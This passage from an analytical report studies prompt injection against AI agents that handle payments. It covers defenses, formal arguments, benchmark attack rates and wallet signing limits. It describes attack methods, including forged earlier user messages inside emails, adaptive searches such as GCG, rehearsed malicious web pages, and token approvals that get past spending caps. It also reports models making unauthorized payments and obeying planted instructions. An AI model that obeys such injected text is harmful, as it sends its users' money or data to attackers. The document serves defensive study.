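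Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE, a design first published in March 2025, on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, without training them against attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set of indirect injections and from 45 to 36 percent on another. On the second set, Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE's rotation than without it. Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem calls for. Its results show that a model the theorem doesn't apply to can still obey attackers, because even when the mark is reliable, the model has to learn how to respond to it.

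*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) adds small networks that change the model's internal representation of any text the software has marked, in almost every layer. Penman trained these networks to keep the model from obeying marked text, and compares the mark to the NX bit, a processor feature that stops a computer from running data as a program. In August 2026, the method reduced the success rate of one set of ready-made attacks against Qwen3.5-9B from 99.0 to 0.5 percent. The model could still answer questions about marked passages and quote them exactly.

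The comparison with the NX bit is only partly right. A processor will never run data marked by the NX bit. No text can remove an overlay's mark, but the model's response to the mark is learned, and the attacker's text can influence that response.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes the strictest of these designs, which limits what the model can take in. Every token is labeled with its source. When the model is about to draw on untrusted text, the software subtracts a learned amount from the attention score, so the text has very little effect on the output. In September 2026, at most 0.03 percent of attacks on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in each of three test sets that differed from the training examples.

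However, the training relied heavily on precise labels. Zhang and colleagues inserted hostile sentences into ordinary documents and labeled only those sentences as untrusted. The furniture maker's software can't do this, because it can detect that a message came by email but not which sentences are hostile. If it labels all email as untrusted, the model can hardly use the account number on the real invoice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate content along with attacks. They suggest separate labels for trusted and untrusted documents, but someone would then have to decide which invoices to trust.

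Penman's overlay avoids this problem because the model can still use the facts in a marked email. But those facts can include a thief's account number, so a model that ignored every instruction in its email could still pay the thief.

### Honest documents contain instructions too

The bookkeeper asked the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. An invoice is a request for money with directions for sending it, so an agent that ignored all requests and directions in its mail could not do this job. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give other examples. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarizing a software problem may find that the problem depends on a second one, and reasonably decide to summarize both. They argue that whether a change of plan is acceptable depends on where the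 new text came from and how far the change goes.

Rules for detecting injections run into the same difficulty. *AgentWatcher* (2026), an injection monitor, has a rule that exempts content from any source the user's task names. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor should not treat instructions identified as coming from that email as an injection. This exemption keeps the monitor from blocking ordinary work, but it also gives an attacker a good reason to pose as Alice or any other source the task names.

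*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) turns this into a formal argument. In the invoice example, the timber supplier may have changed banks and sent its new account number, or the stranger may have sent exactly the same message. An agent with no other information must pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. Its chance of paying the stranger is p, and its chance of refusing the honest supplier is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more. A better model doesn't help, because the message is the same in both cases.

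The theorem holds only when the two worlds look the same to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every system has such a pair, and they say that further verification can remove it. If the bookkeeper calls the supplier on a number already on file, she can tell the two worlds apart. The argument does establish that the missing information has to come from somewhere other than the message.

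They also tested attacks that have none of the usual signs. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, with only one email in each pair claiming that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, did about as well as chance at telling them apart. This is a hard test for a detector that sees only the email, because whether the claim is true depends on what the user has authorized.

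The models that received such emails also saw the user's request, but they still made mistakes. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54 percent of the emails that claimed permission. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, replied to 88 percent. In another experiment, reported in May 2026, an attacking model could revise its emails over up to 45 attempts per case. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorized email in 96.7 percent of 150 cases. Its most common trick was to include a forged earlier message from the user in the email, as if the user had already agreed.

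Software outside the model can give a guarantee, but it may also block legitimate requests. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves that an injected request is harmless if a monitor must deny that kind of request once untrusted content may have influenced the agent. For the furniture maker, a monitor that denied all payments after the agent had read its mail would stop the stranger, but also the bookkeeper's invoice. A monitor that denied only payments to unfamiliar accounts would let most invoices through, but the supplier that really had changed banks would have to wait for a person to approve the payment.

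So the argument from meaning applies to any model, however well it separates instructions from data. But it covers fewer attacks than the architectural argument. It doesn't cover a web page that tells a model to buy a fake software license, because the user's request gives the model no reason to buy one, and a better model could refuse.

### A small error rate and an attacker who searches

Resisting 99 percent of attacks would be a respectable result for a spam filter, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that in security the attacker will use the remaining 1 percent. If each email has an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

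Even this calculation understates the risk, because it assumes that the attacker guesses at random. Attackers can look at what failed and change it, which can make them far more successful. The ready-made attacks that succeeded against Penman's overlay 0.5 percent of the time came from a benchmark called AlpacaFarm. Penman then tested 50 items from the same benchmark with GCG, a program that uses a model's internal values to search for strings of tokens that make the model obey injected instructions. GCG succeeded on 72 percent of them, and still succeeded on 14 percent after Penman trained the overlay against attacks of this kind. All these figures are for Qwen3.5-9B in August 2026.

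The design that Zhang and colleagues tested resisted attack better. GCG succeeded in 1.44 percent of cases against LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with their source labels, compared with 50.71 percent without a defense. However, they searched for one string that would work across many examples, which is harder than finding a new string for each. Some of this resistance came from keeping the model from using untrusted text at all.

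GCG needs a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that the developer set in training. An outsider attacking a commercial model doesn't have them, and may not know whether an email worked until money arrives. Failed attempts can also expose an attacker, which is why David C recommends logging failed tool calls. So the argument about adversaries doesn't prove that every attacker will succeed, but it does show that an average over a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of what will happen when someone looks for an attack that isn't on the list.

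### People are deceived too

Firms let human bookkeepers pay bills even though a bookkeeper could also fall for the stranger's email. It may be unreasonable to demand a guarantee from a model when nobody demands one from a person.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection, like online scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is its web browser with a built-in agent. The company called guarantees "challenging" and said it hoped to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. To find weaknesses before attackers do, OpenAI trained a model to attack its own agent, then trained the agent against the attacks that worked. Its goal is an agent that users can trust as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

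The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit human failings such as inattention and haste, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that the developer is responsible for fixing. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or makes it seem acceptable that agents fall for attacks because people do.

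The criticism is right about some attacks. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter instead. Few colleagues would make that mistake, and OpenAI says the agent now catches it. But the criticism doesn't fit the false account number very well. Neither a clerk nor a model can tell from the email alone that the number is false, and no change to the model's architecture would supply that fact.

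The comparison with people also leaves out the controls firms place on them. A bookkeeper may need a second signature for payments above a certain amount, or have to call a supplier before changing its bank details. These controls exist because people make mistakes, and they work even when the bookkeeper believes a fraudulent email. Many firms can also run agents on the same model, so an attack that works on one agent may work on the others, whereas a trick that fools one bookkeeper may not fool another.

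Still, a low enough error rate could be acceptable for some jobs. Suppose the furniture maker's agent receives 1,000 fraudulent emails a year and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success. On average, one will succeed each year. The agent may still be worth having for the time it saves if that fraud costs the firm $4,200, but almost certainly not if it can empty an account holding $300,000. These numbers are invented, and the 0.1 percent rate would have to hold against attackers who keep adjusting their emails.

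## How often do attacks still succeed against current models?

Some developers now measure error rates close to the 0.1 percent per fraudulent email assumed above for the furniture maker. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model, found that about 0.2 percent of indirect injections worked. But in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, attacks on the same model worked in 7.6 percent of cases. The two tests used different attacks and counted success differently, so interpreting the percentages requires knowing what each one counts and how the developer had defended the model.

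### Training against an automated attacker

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, a ranking OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and text from anyone else should not take the agent beyond what the user asked for. Training presents conversations in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked text. The learned behavior can fail when a conflict looks unlike those in training.

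A developer therefore needs a large and varied supply of attacks to train on, and people write them slowly. In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), from July, the company presented a model that it had trained to attack other models. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the training, which works by self-play:

1. GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models train at the same time on a broad set of scenarios.
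2. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection.
3. A defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Without the task, a model could do well by ignoring all its mail, and it would never pay an invoice.
4. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

GPT-Red, an automated attacker, found successful indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers did. GPT-5.1 was several versions old by then. GPT-Red gives defenders far more practice than people could, but only against its own ways of attacking.

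### Screening what the model reads and does

A developer can also put classifiers around the model, smaller programs that sort text or actions into safe and suspicious. Anthropic describes two kinds in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Its "probes" inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Another classifier checks the model's tool calls and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Many of Anthropic's products use the probes, and some offer both together as "auto mode".

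Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. This is plausible for a web page with a hidden order to upload the user's files, since both the order and the upload look odd, but less so for the stranger's invoice. A polite notice of a new account number does not look like an injected instruction, and a payment of $4,200 to a timber supplier is what the bookkeeper asked for. The email could get past both layers because it looks like ordinary business, in which case their failures would not be independent.

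### The newest measurements

The most recent figures are in PromptArmor's FrontierBreach, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026. PromptArmor took professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and planted attacks modeled on ones its staff had found in real use. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems. The results are for k = 5, which normally means five attempts at each case.

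Attacks succeeded in 2.4 percent of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3 percent against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6 percent against GPT-6 Astra, and 10.0 percent against both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5. The margins of error, 3.8 percentage points for Astra and 4.2 for Fable 5.2, are too wide to show which of those two is more robust. The difference between the best and worst models is clear, since attacks succeeded in 91.4 percent of cases against Grok 4.5. The average over the original 21 models was 34.9 percent. PromptArmor advertises its high success rates against leading models, so this test is probably harder than most.

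On October 7, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The other 2.87 percent of indirect attacks succeeded.

A month earlier, OpenAI reported that 99.79 percent of indirect attacks against GPT-6 Astra failed, so 0.21 percent succeeded. If the two tests were the same, an operator who chose Sol over Astra would face nearly 14 times as many successful attacks. Both figures are averages over single queries, so they don't directly measure how often an attacker who tries again after a failure would succeed.

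OpenAI's card also includes a result from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers to turn the best attacks into a benchmark. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tool use. An attack counts as successful if it makes the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeds.

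On this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5 percent in September 2026, with its safeguards on, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0 percent, so Astra improved on Sol about threefold. On OpenAI's internal test, the improvement was about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. Part of the difference may come from how the two tests count attempts. But OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and used GPT-Red's attacks for the internal test, and a model should do better against the kind of attacker it trained with. The Gray Swan attacks came from competitions outside the company.

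OpenAI also measured how often its models made unauthorized payments without an attacker involved, in workplace tasks with confusing instructions and permissions. The rate was 38.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI added a policy on when the model should stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 7.4 and 4.3 percent. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates should be lower in ordinary bookkeeping.

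In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent found a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of samples. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27 percent of samples but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this kind of misbehavior.

### Claude Opus 5 and the models before it

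In July 2026, Anthropic used an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, 2.6 percent for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5 percent, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 percent.

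Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent come from different sets of attacks, so Opus 5 is not necessarily four times as robust. OpenAI's card uses 1,810 attacks, some from a later competition. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in both cards, scored 20.0 percent on the older set and 27.0 percent on the newer one. The newer set is probably harder, though differences in safeguards or model version may also have contributed to the gap.

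The same model can also look much weaker when a test counts repeated attempts. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on OpenAI's internal test, which averages over single queries. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Sol succeeded 20.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts but 3.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, so most of the gap between the two tests comes from allowing more attempts. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse within 15 attempts, Terra at 30.4 percent and Luna at 43.9 percent. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less often than indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026).

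Anthropic also ran attacks in three kinds of working environment. In the table, the percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the fraction is the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt. All results are from July 2026, for models that reason before they act. The safeguards are auto mode in the browser and probes alone elsewhere.

| Environment | Attempts | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards on |
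|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5%, 81/129 | 3.70%, 11/129 | 0%, 0/129 |
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 7.03%, 23/40 | 0.56%, 13/40 | 0.18%, 4/40 |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 7.14%, 7/14 | 0.54%, 1/14 | 0.25%, 1/14 |

Opus 5 is clearly more robust than Opus 4.8 in all three. In the coding test, the automated attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, had optimized its attacks against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so an attacker optimized against Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often. For computer use, the attacker optimized its attacks directly on the test cases.

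Changing tests can make the trend in attack success rates look steadier or more erratic than it is. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had reached nearly perfect scores, and OpenAI has dropped two internal tests for the same reason. A developer that replaces an easy test with a hard one can report a higher attack success rate even when its newer model resists attacks better.

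The safeguards can also change which model an attacker faces. Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, is a version of a more powerful model with extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). When these restrictions apply, a fallback model takes over. According to a blog post about the release, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), every successful attack in the card's tests happened on the fallback model. If so, an attacker who could trigger the switch would have an easier target than the model the operator chose.

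### What zero successes in 129 scenarios means

The zero attack success rate in the browser test attracted a lot of attention. The Decoder reported it in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article explains that the rate was zero only with auto mode on.

Opus 5's zero reflects auto mode, the software around the model, more than the model itself. In the same browser test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7 percent of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 31.5 percent to 0.08 percent, a single success in 1,290 attempts. An operator who runs Opus 5 without auto mode should expect a rate closer to 3.70 percent. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Opus 5, at 0.93 percent.

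Even with auto mode, a score of zero in 129 scenarios can't rule out a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If each scenario independently has the same chance p of a break, the chance of seeing no breaks is (1 − p)^129, which is above 5 percent for any p below about 2.3 percent.

The limit of 2.3 percent per scenario is safer to use than a limit per attempt, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Without safeguards, roughly 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and more than 40 percent of the attempts in those 11 succeeded. Each scenario had 10 attempts. If all 1,290 attempts had been independent, the same calculation would give a limit of 0.23 percent per attempt.

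Both limits depend on future attacks resembling the ones in the test. The test was harsher than real life in one respect, because Anthropic chose only environments in which the model was sure to see the attack. But a thief can refine an attack over more than ten attempts.

### What happens after many attempts

The Gray Swan score for Opus 5 was 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, then 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.02, which makes p about 0.13 percent. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would then succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^1000, or about 74 percent.

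The table uses published results to show how far real attempts are from independent. It calculates the success rate that many independent attempts would give, based on the rate for a single attempt, and compares this with the measured rate. The Claude models were tested without extra safeguards in all of these results. VentureBeat reported the Claude Opus 4.6 figures from the model's system card. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures, which used an older Gray Swan benchmark, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

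| Model and month | Test | Single attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
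| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Older Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured result is lower every time because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54 percent, but all of them were in one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5 percent of the attempts in that scenario succeeded, and none of the 2,600 attempts in the others did.

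For an attacker who doesn't learn from failure, a success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts therefore implies a rate between 2.0 and 74 percent within 1,000 attempts. The rate would stay at 2.0 percent if a few scenarios were vulnerable and the rest couldn't be broken at all. The benchmark has only about 40 attacks per scenario, which is too few to narrow the range.

However, attackers learn, which raises their chance of success. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, an attacking model that could revise its emails succeeded in nearly every case. Such an attacker's later attempts are more likely to succeed than its first, so the 74 percent ceiling no longer applies.

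Detection further lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. A stranger who sends the furniture maker 1,000 fake invoices will probably be blocklisted long before the last one. Anthropic makes this argument about its own tests, which it calls deliberately permissive. The test attacker knows the scenario and gets many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks discovery with every failure.

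### One page that many agents read

The argument from detection works for email to a single firm but is weaker for a web page, where the attacker writes the text once and waits for visitors. Anthropic notes that a single attack on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.13 percent chance of obeying it, 13 will obey on average. Each operator sees at most one attempt, so nobody sees a suspicious run of failures. A success rate that the furniture maker could tolerate can still be profitable for the attacker.

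The number of agents fooled can vary widely around the average. If the agents run on the same model with similar software, they will tend to react to the page in the same way, so most attacks would fool almost none of them, and a rare one might fool hundreds.

Anyone can rent access to a commercial model, build an agent similar to the ones they want to attack, and test pages on it until one works. The eventual victims can't see the failed attempts, which happen on the attacker's own account. The attacker still has to guess at each victim's instructions and tools, so a page that works in testing may fail elsewhere. But the attacker publishes only the best page, so the average success rate across a benchmark's attacks doesn't apply. If that page worked 7.5 percent of the time, as attacks did in the one weak computer-use scenario for Opus 5, the same 10,000 visits would produce 750 hijacked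 agents.

Model providers can respond by watching for customers who rehearse attacks, or by updating a classifier after discovering a malicious page. An update protects all of the classifier's users at the same time, which a firm can't do by training its bookkeepers to spot fraud. But it only helps agents that read the page after the update.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Low success rates have misled researchers before. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that testing against a fixed list of attacks can give a false sense of security, and cites a paper by Nasr and colleagues from October 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed new attacks for each defense, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and human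 testers. Most of the defenses then failed against more than 90 percent of the attacks.

That result is more than a year old, and developers have since changed how they test. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results against Shade and GPT-Red, which are both adaptive attackers. But attackers still get to go last. A developer tests a model, publishes the results and releases it, and attackers can then study it for as long as it stays in use. For this reason, Anthropic has also paid outsiders to attack its latest models in a live bug bounty, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

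Attack success rates against a single model can vary widely between tests, so an operator who reads only one result may misjudge the risk. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same kind of attack came through a graphical interface, it succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 percent of scenarios, and in 57.1 percent with safeguards on. In May 2026, attacks on the model succeeded in 10.7 percent of cases in LivePI, the test by Zhao and colleagues.

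Opus 4.6 had the lowest total attack success rate of the five models tested on LivePI, at 10.7 percent. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, also from May 2026, lists the others as Kimi K2.5 at 16.6 percent, GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2, GLM-5 at 27.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.6. These totals are averages over many channels, including the group chats in which every model obeyed an outsider every time, so Opus 4.6's total would greatly understate the risk for an agent in a group chat with customers.

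LivePI tested models older than Opus 5, so its totals don't refute the browser result. But researchers were still successfully attacking deployed agents in the month Anthropic released Opus 5, when separate teams published the four attacks that Constantin reported. In Zscaler's test the same month, four of 26 models paid for a fake license because of one ordinary web page. Many operators use older or cheaper models than those with the best results in the system cards.

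The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The measurements strongly support his second claim. In Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate before any safeguards fell by a factor of more than eight from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, within a few months.

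The improvement may not extend to the stranger's invoice. Anthropic counts an attack as successful when the model follows a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, and an email that only states a new account number contains no such instruction.

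## Why does the loss depend on what the agent can sign?

Suppose the stranger's email makes the furniture maker's agent keep requesting whatever the stranger wants until someone notices. The firm's loss then depends on which of those requests the signer accepts.

### The worst-case loss

Let S be the set of transaction sequences that the signer will accept, and let loss(s) be what the firm loses if sequence s goes through. An attacker who controls every request still has to choose a sequence from S, so the firm can't lose more than

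max loss(s), taken over every s in S.

This is the worst-case loss, and it doesn't depend on the model's error rate. A model that obeys every email and a model that obeys one in a million have the same worst-case loss if they use the same signer.

S has to contain sequences, because a rule that accepts one small payment may accept a hundred of them. The loss also has to include what other people can do later with a signature. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the "authority closure" of a signature as every sequence of transfers that someone holding the signature could cause. Some of those transfers may happen weeks after the agent's last request. Prices and contracts can also change between signing and execution, so the maximum has to cover any change an attacker could bring about.

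The error rate still determines how often a loss occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year and the worst-case loss is $100,000. The expected loss is then at most $1,000 a year. A model ten times as robust would reduce that maximum to $100, and a signer that limits losses to $6,000 would reduce it to $60. These averages are similar, but a successful attack could still cost the firm with the better model $100,000, compared with $6,000 for the firm with the stricter signer. The $6,000 limit also follows from the signer's rules, while the operator has to estimate the 1 percent from tests. An adaptive attacker may succeed more often than those tests suggest.

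OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar case by comparing an agent to a customer-service employee who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie, and some lies will work, so the company's software limits how much any one customer can get back. OpenAI recommends building the controls that a person in the agent's position would be subject to.

The inequality is almost true by definition. It is useful in practice only if the signer is outside the agent's control, the agent can't enlarge S, and the signer's rules are fixed. If the signer were a second language model that reviewed each payment, S would contain every payment that some wording could get it to approve, which might be all of them.

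### A protected key still signs

Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, offers wallets for agents. According to Circle's *Agent Wallets*, the system splits control of the key into two shares and never exposes them to the agent. But Circle says the agent can still use the wallet to request transfers, swaps, moves to other blockchains, calls to smart contracts, and signatures on messages. An attacker who controls the agent can request all of these without seeing the key.

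The same distinction appears in a February 2026 bug report about AgentKit, Coinbase's software for connecting agents to wallets. According to x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection*, written by the person who filed the report, injected text could, without any confirmation step, make an agent send tokens to an attacker or grant practically unlimited approvals. The author attributed the problem to "execution control", since the attack exposed no private key.

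Hiding the key is still necessary, because anyone with a copy can bypass the signing service's rules and sign any transaction the account allows. For this reason, *Proof-Gated Signing* excludes from its guarantee any agent that holds the key and can call the wallet directly. Even when the key is protected, the operator has to limit what the signing service will sign.

Algithami sorts blockchain agents into five patterns, including agents that only read the ledger, agents that prepare transactions for someone else to sign, and agents that sign on their own. The furniture maker could use the same model in any of these roles. The model would be just as easy to fool in each, but the worst-case loss would range from nothing to the whole wallet.

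### What one signature can permit

Signature requests can have very different consequences. The table lists the main types of request, along with card payments for comparison. ERC-3009 is a standard for signed payment orders that someone else can submit, and EIP-7702 lets an ordinary Ethereum account install program code.

| What the agent obtains | What it permits | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
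| Token transfer | One payment of a fixed amount to a fixed recipient | After one use, though a signed transfer that nobody has submitted has no expiry date |
| Unlimited token approval | The named spender can send the wallet's whole balance of that token to anyone, including later deposits | When the owner revokes it |
| Off-chain permit | The same kind of approval, created by a signed message | When the spender uses it up or the owner revokes it |
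| ERC-3009 payment order | One payment of a fixed amount to a fixed recipient | After one use or at the signed expiry time |
| Change of contract ownership | The new owner can do whatever the contract allows its owner to do, such as withdraw its funds | When the new owner gives it up |
| EIP-7702 code installation | The installed code can act for the account, so hostile code can take every token in it | No expiry date |
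| Card payment | One charge, which the card issuer can check against limits on merchant, amount and date | After the charge, which the cardholder may be able to dispute |

Cards differ from the other rows because somebody checks the payment against the customer's instructions before the money moves. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a card issuer can make this check when it has created a card credential for a particular purchase. On a blockchain, only the token contract checks the payment, and it checks only the fields in the signed message. The contract can't enforce a condition that is in the bookkeeper's instructions but not in the message.

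Their measurements show that a missing condition isn't always dangerous. They sampled 26,653 signed USDC payment orders on Base, a network built on Ethereum, and found that anyone with a copy of the signature could have submitted 98.7 percent of them. But each order fixes the recipient and the amount, so a stranger who submitted one would only send the signed amount to the right merchant.

Token approvals are more dangerous. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* proves what a signature needs to stay within an instruction such as "pay this supplier at most $4,200 by Friday". The signed fields, or the code of a trusted contract, must fix the recipient and cap the total, and the payment must be possible only within the permitted time. An ordinary token approval can't meet these conditions, whatever amount it states, because the spender chooses the recipient and the approval doesn't expire.

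One of their tests used a permit for the correct amount, 285.09 USDC, with the correct payee as the spender and a deadline about 31 hours after signing. On a local copy of the contracts, the attacker submitted the permit at once, then sent the full amount to their own address almost 32 days after signing. The deadline applied only to submitting the permit, and nothing limited when the spender could use the resulting approval.

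This test assumes that the payee is dishonest or that someone has stolen the payee's key. A firm that trusts its supplier could reasonably accept more risk. You et al. also analyze a relaxed standard, which still counts the money as paid if the payee collects it and sends it elsewhere. Ordinary approvals fail even this standard because they have no expiry date.

The amount an agent signs for can also be a poor guide to how much the firm could lose. If an agent misplaces a decimal point and requests a transfer far larger than the wallet's balance, the transfer fails and the firm loses nothing. If it makes the same mistake in an approval, the spender can take the whole balance.

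Changing a contract's owner may move no money when the agent signs. *Proof-Gated Signing* includes an attack in which the agent gives the attacker ownership of a vault, a contract that stores the firm's funds, and the attacker empties it afterwards. A signer that checks only the wallet's balance would not detect a problem with the ownership change.

### A wallet with $100,000

Suppose the furniture maker keeps $100,000 in dollar-pegged tokens in the agent's wallet, and the stranger controls every request for three days before the bookkeeper notices.

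| What the signer accepts | Most the stranger can take | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, because the agent has the full key | $100,000 | One transaction |
| Payments of up to $500 each, with no daily cap | $100,000 | 200 transactions |
| Payments of up to $2,000 a day in total, and no approvals | $6,000 | $2,000 on each of three days |
| Payments of up to $2,000 a day in total, with approvals uncounted | $100,000 | One unlimited approval |
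| Nothing without a person's approval | $0, unless a person approves | A proposal that looks like a real invoice |

The $500 cap protects against one large mistake but hardly slows an attacker, since software can request 200 payments in a short time. Someone noticing the first few payments would help, but that protection would come from the person watching rather than the cap.

With a daily cap, the loss after d days is the smaller of $100,000 and $2,000 × d. A bookkeeper who checks the account once a week could find $14,000 missing, and one who never checks could lose everything in 50 days. The loss also depends on when the cap resets. If it resets at midnight and the attack starts just before, 72 hours can include parts of four calendar days, so the stranger can take $8,000 rather than $6,000. For this reason, You et al. count every period that overlaps with the permitted time, and they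 warn that a wallet showing only the daily amount understates what the user has authorized.

An unlimited approval defeats the daily cap if the signer counts only money sent. Signing the approval moves no money, so the signer adds zero to the day's total. The stranger then withdraws the tokens through the token contract, without sending the signer another request. Later deposits may push the loss above $100,000.

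Real products can have gaps of this kind. Circle's *Custom policies* describes caps on how much USDC and EURC (a euro-pegged token) an agent's wallet can move, with a default of 100 USDC a month, and recommends adding a list of permitted contracts. But according to Circle's *Command reference*, the contract rules check which contract the agent calls, not which spender it approves. A rule that permits calls to the USDC contract therefore doesn't restrict who can receive an approval.

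A cap on the total can limit the loss even when an attacker stays within the rules for each transaction. In simulated attacks in *Proof-Gated Signing*, an agent attempted 20 to 30 trades that would each give away a small amount. The signer accepted many of them, but it had a $5,000 budget for the whole session, and the largest loss was $4,760.

The bound can extend to agents that delegate work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that a sub-agent can do no more damage than the agent that created it, if each sub-agent receives only permissions its parent has and a budget no larger than what the parent has left. If the furniture maker's agent gives a helper permission to spend $300 on shipping, an attacker who takes over the helper can take up to $300. The software has to deduct each expense from the budget before it happens, or two helpers could spend the same $300.

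### An agent that raises its own limit

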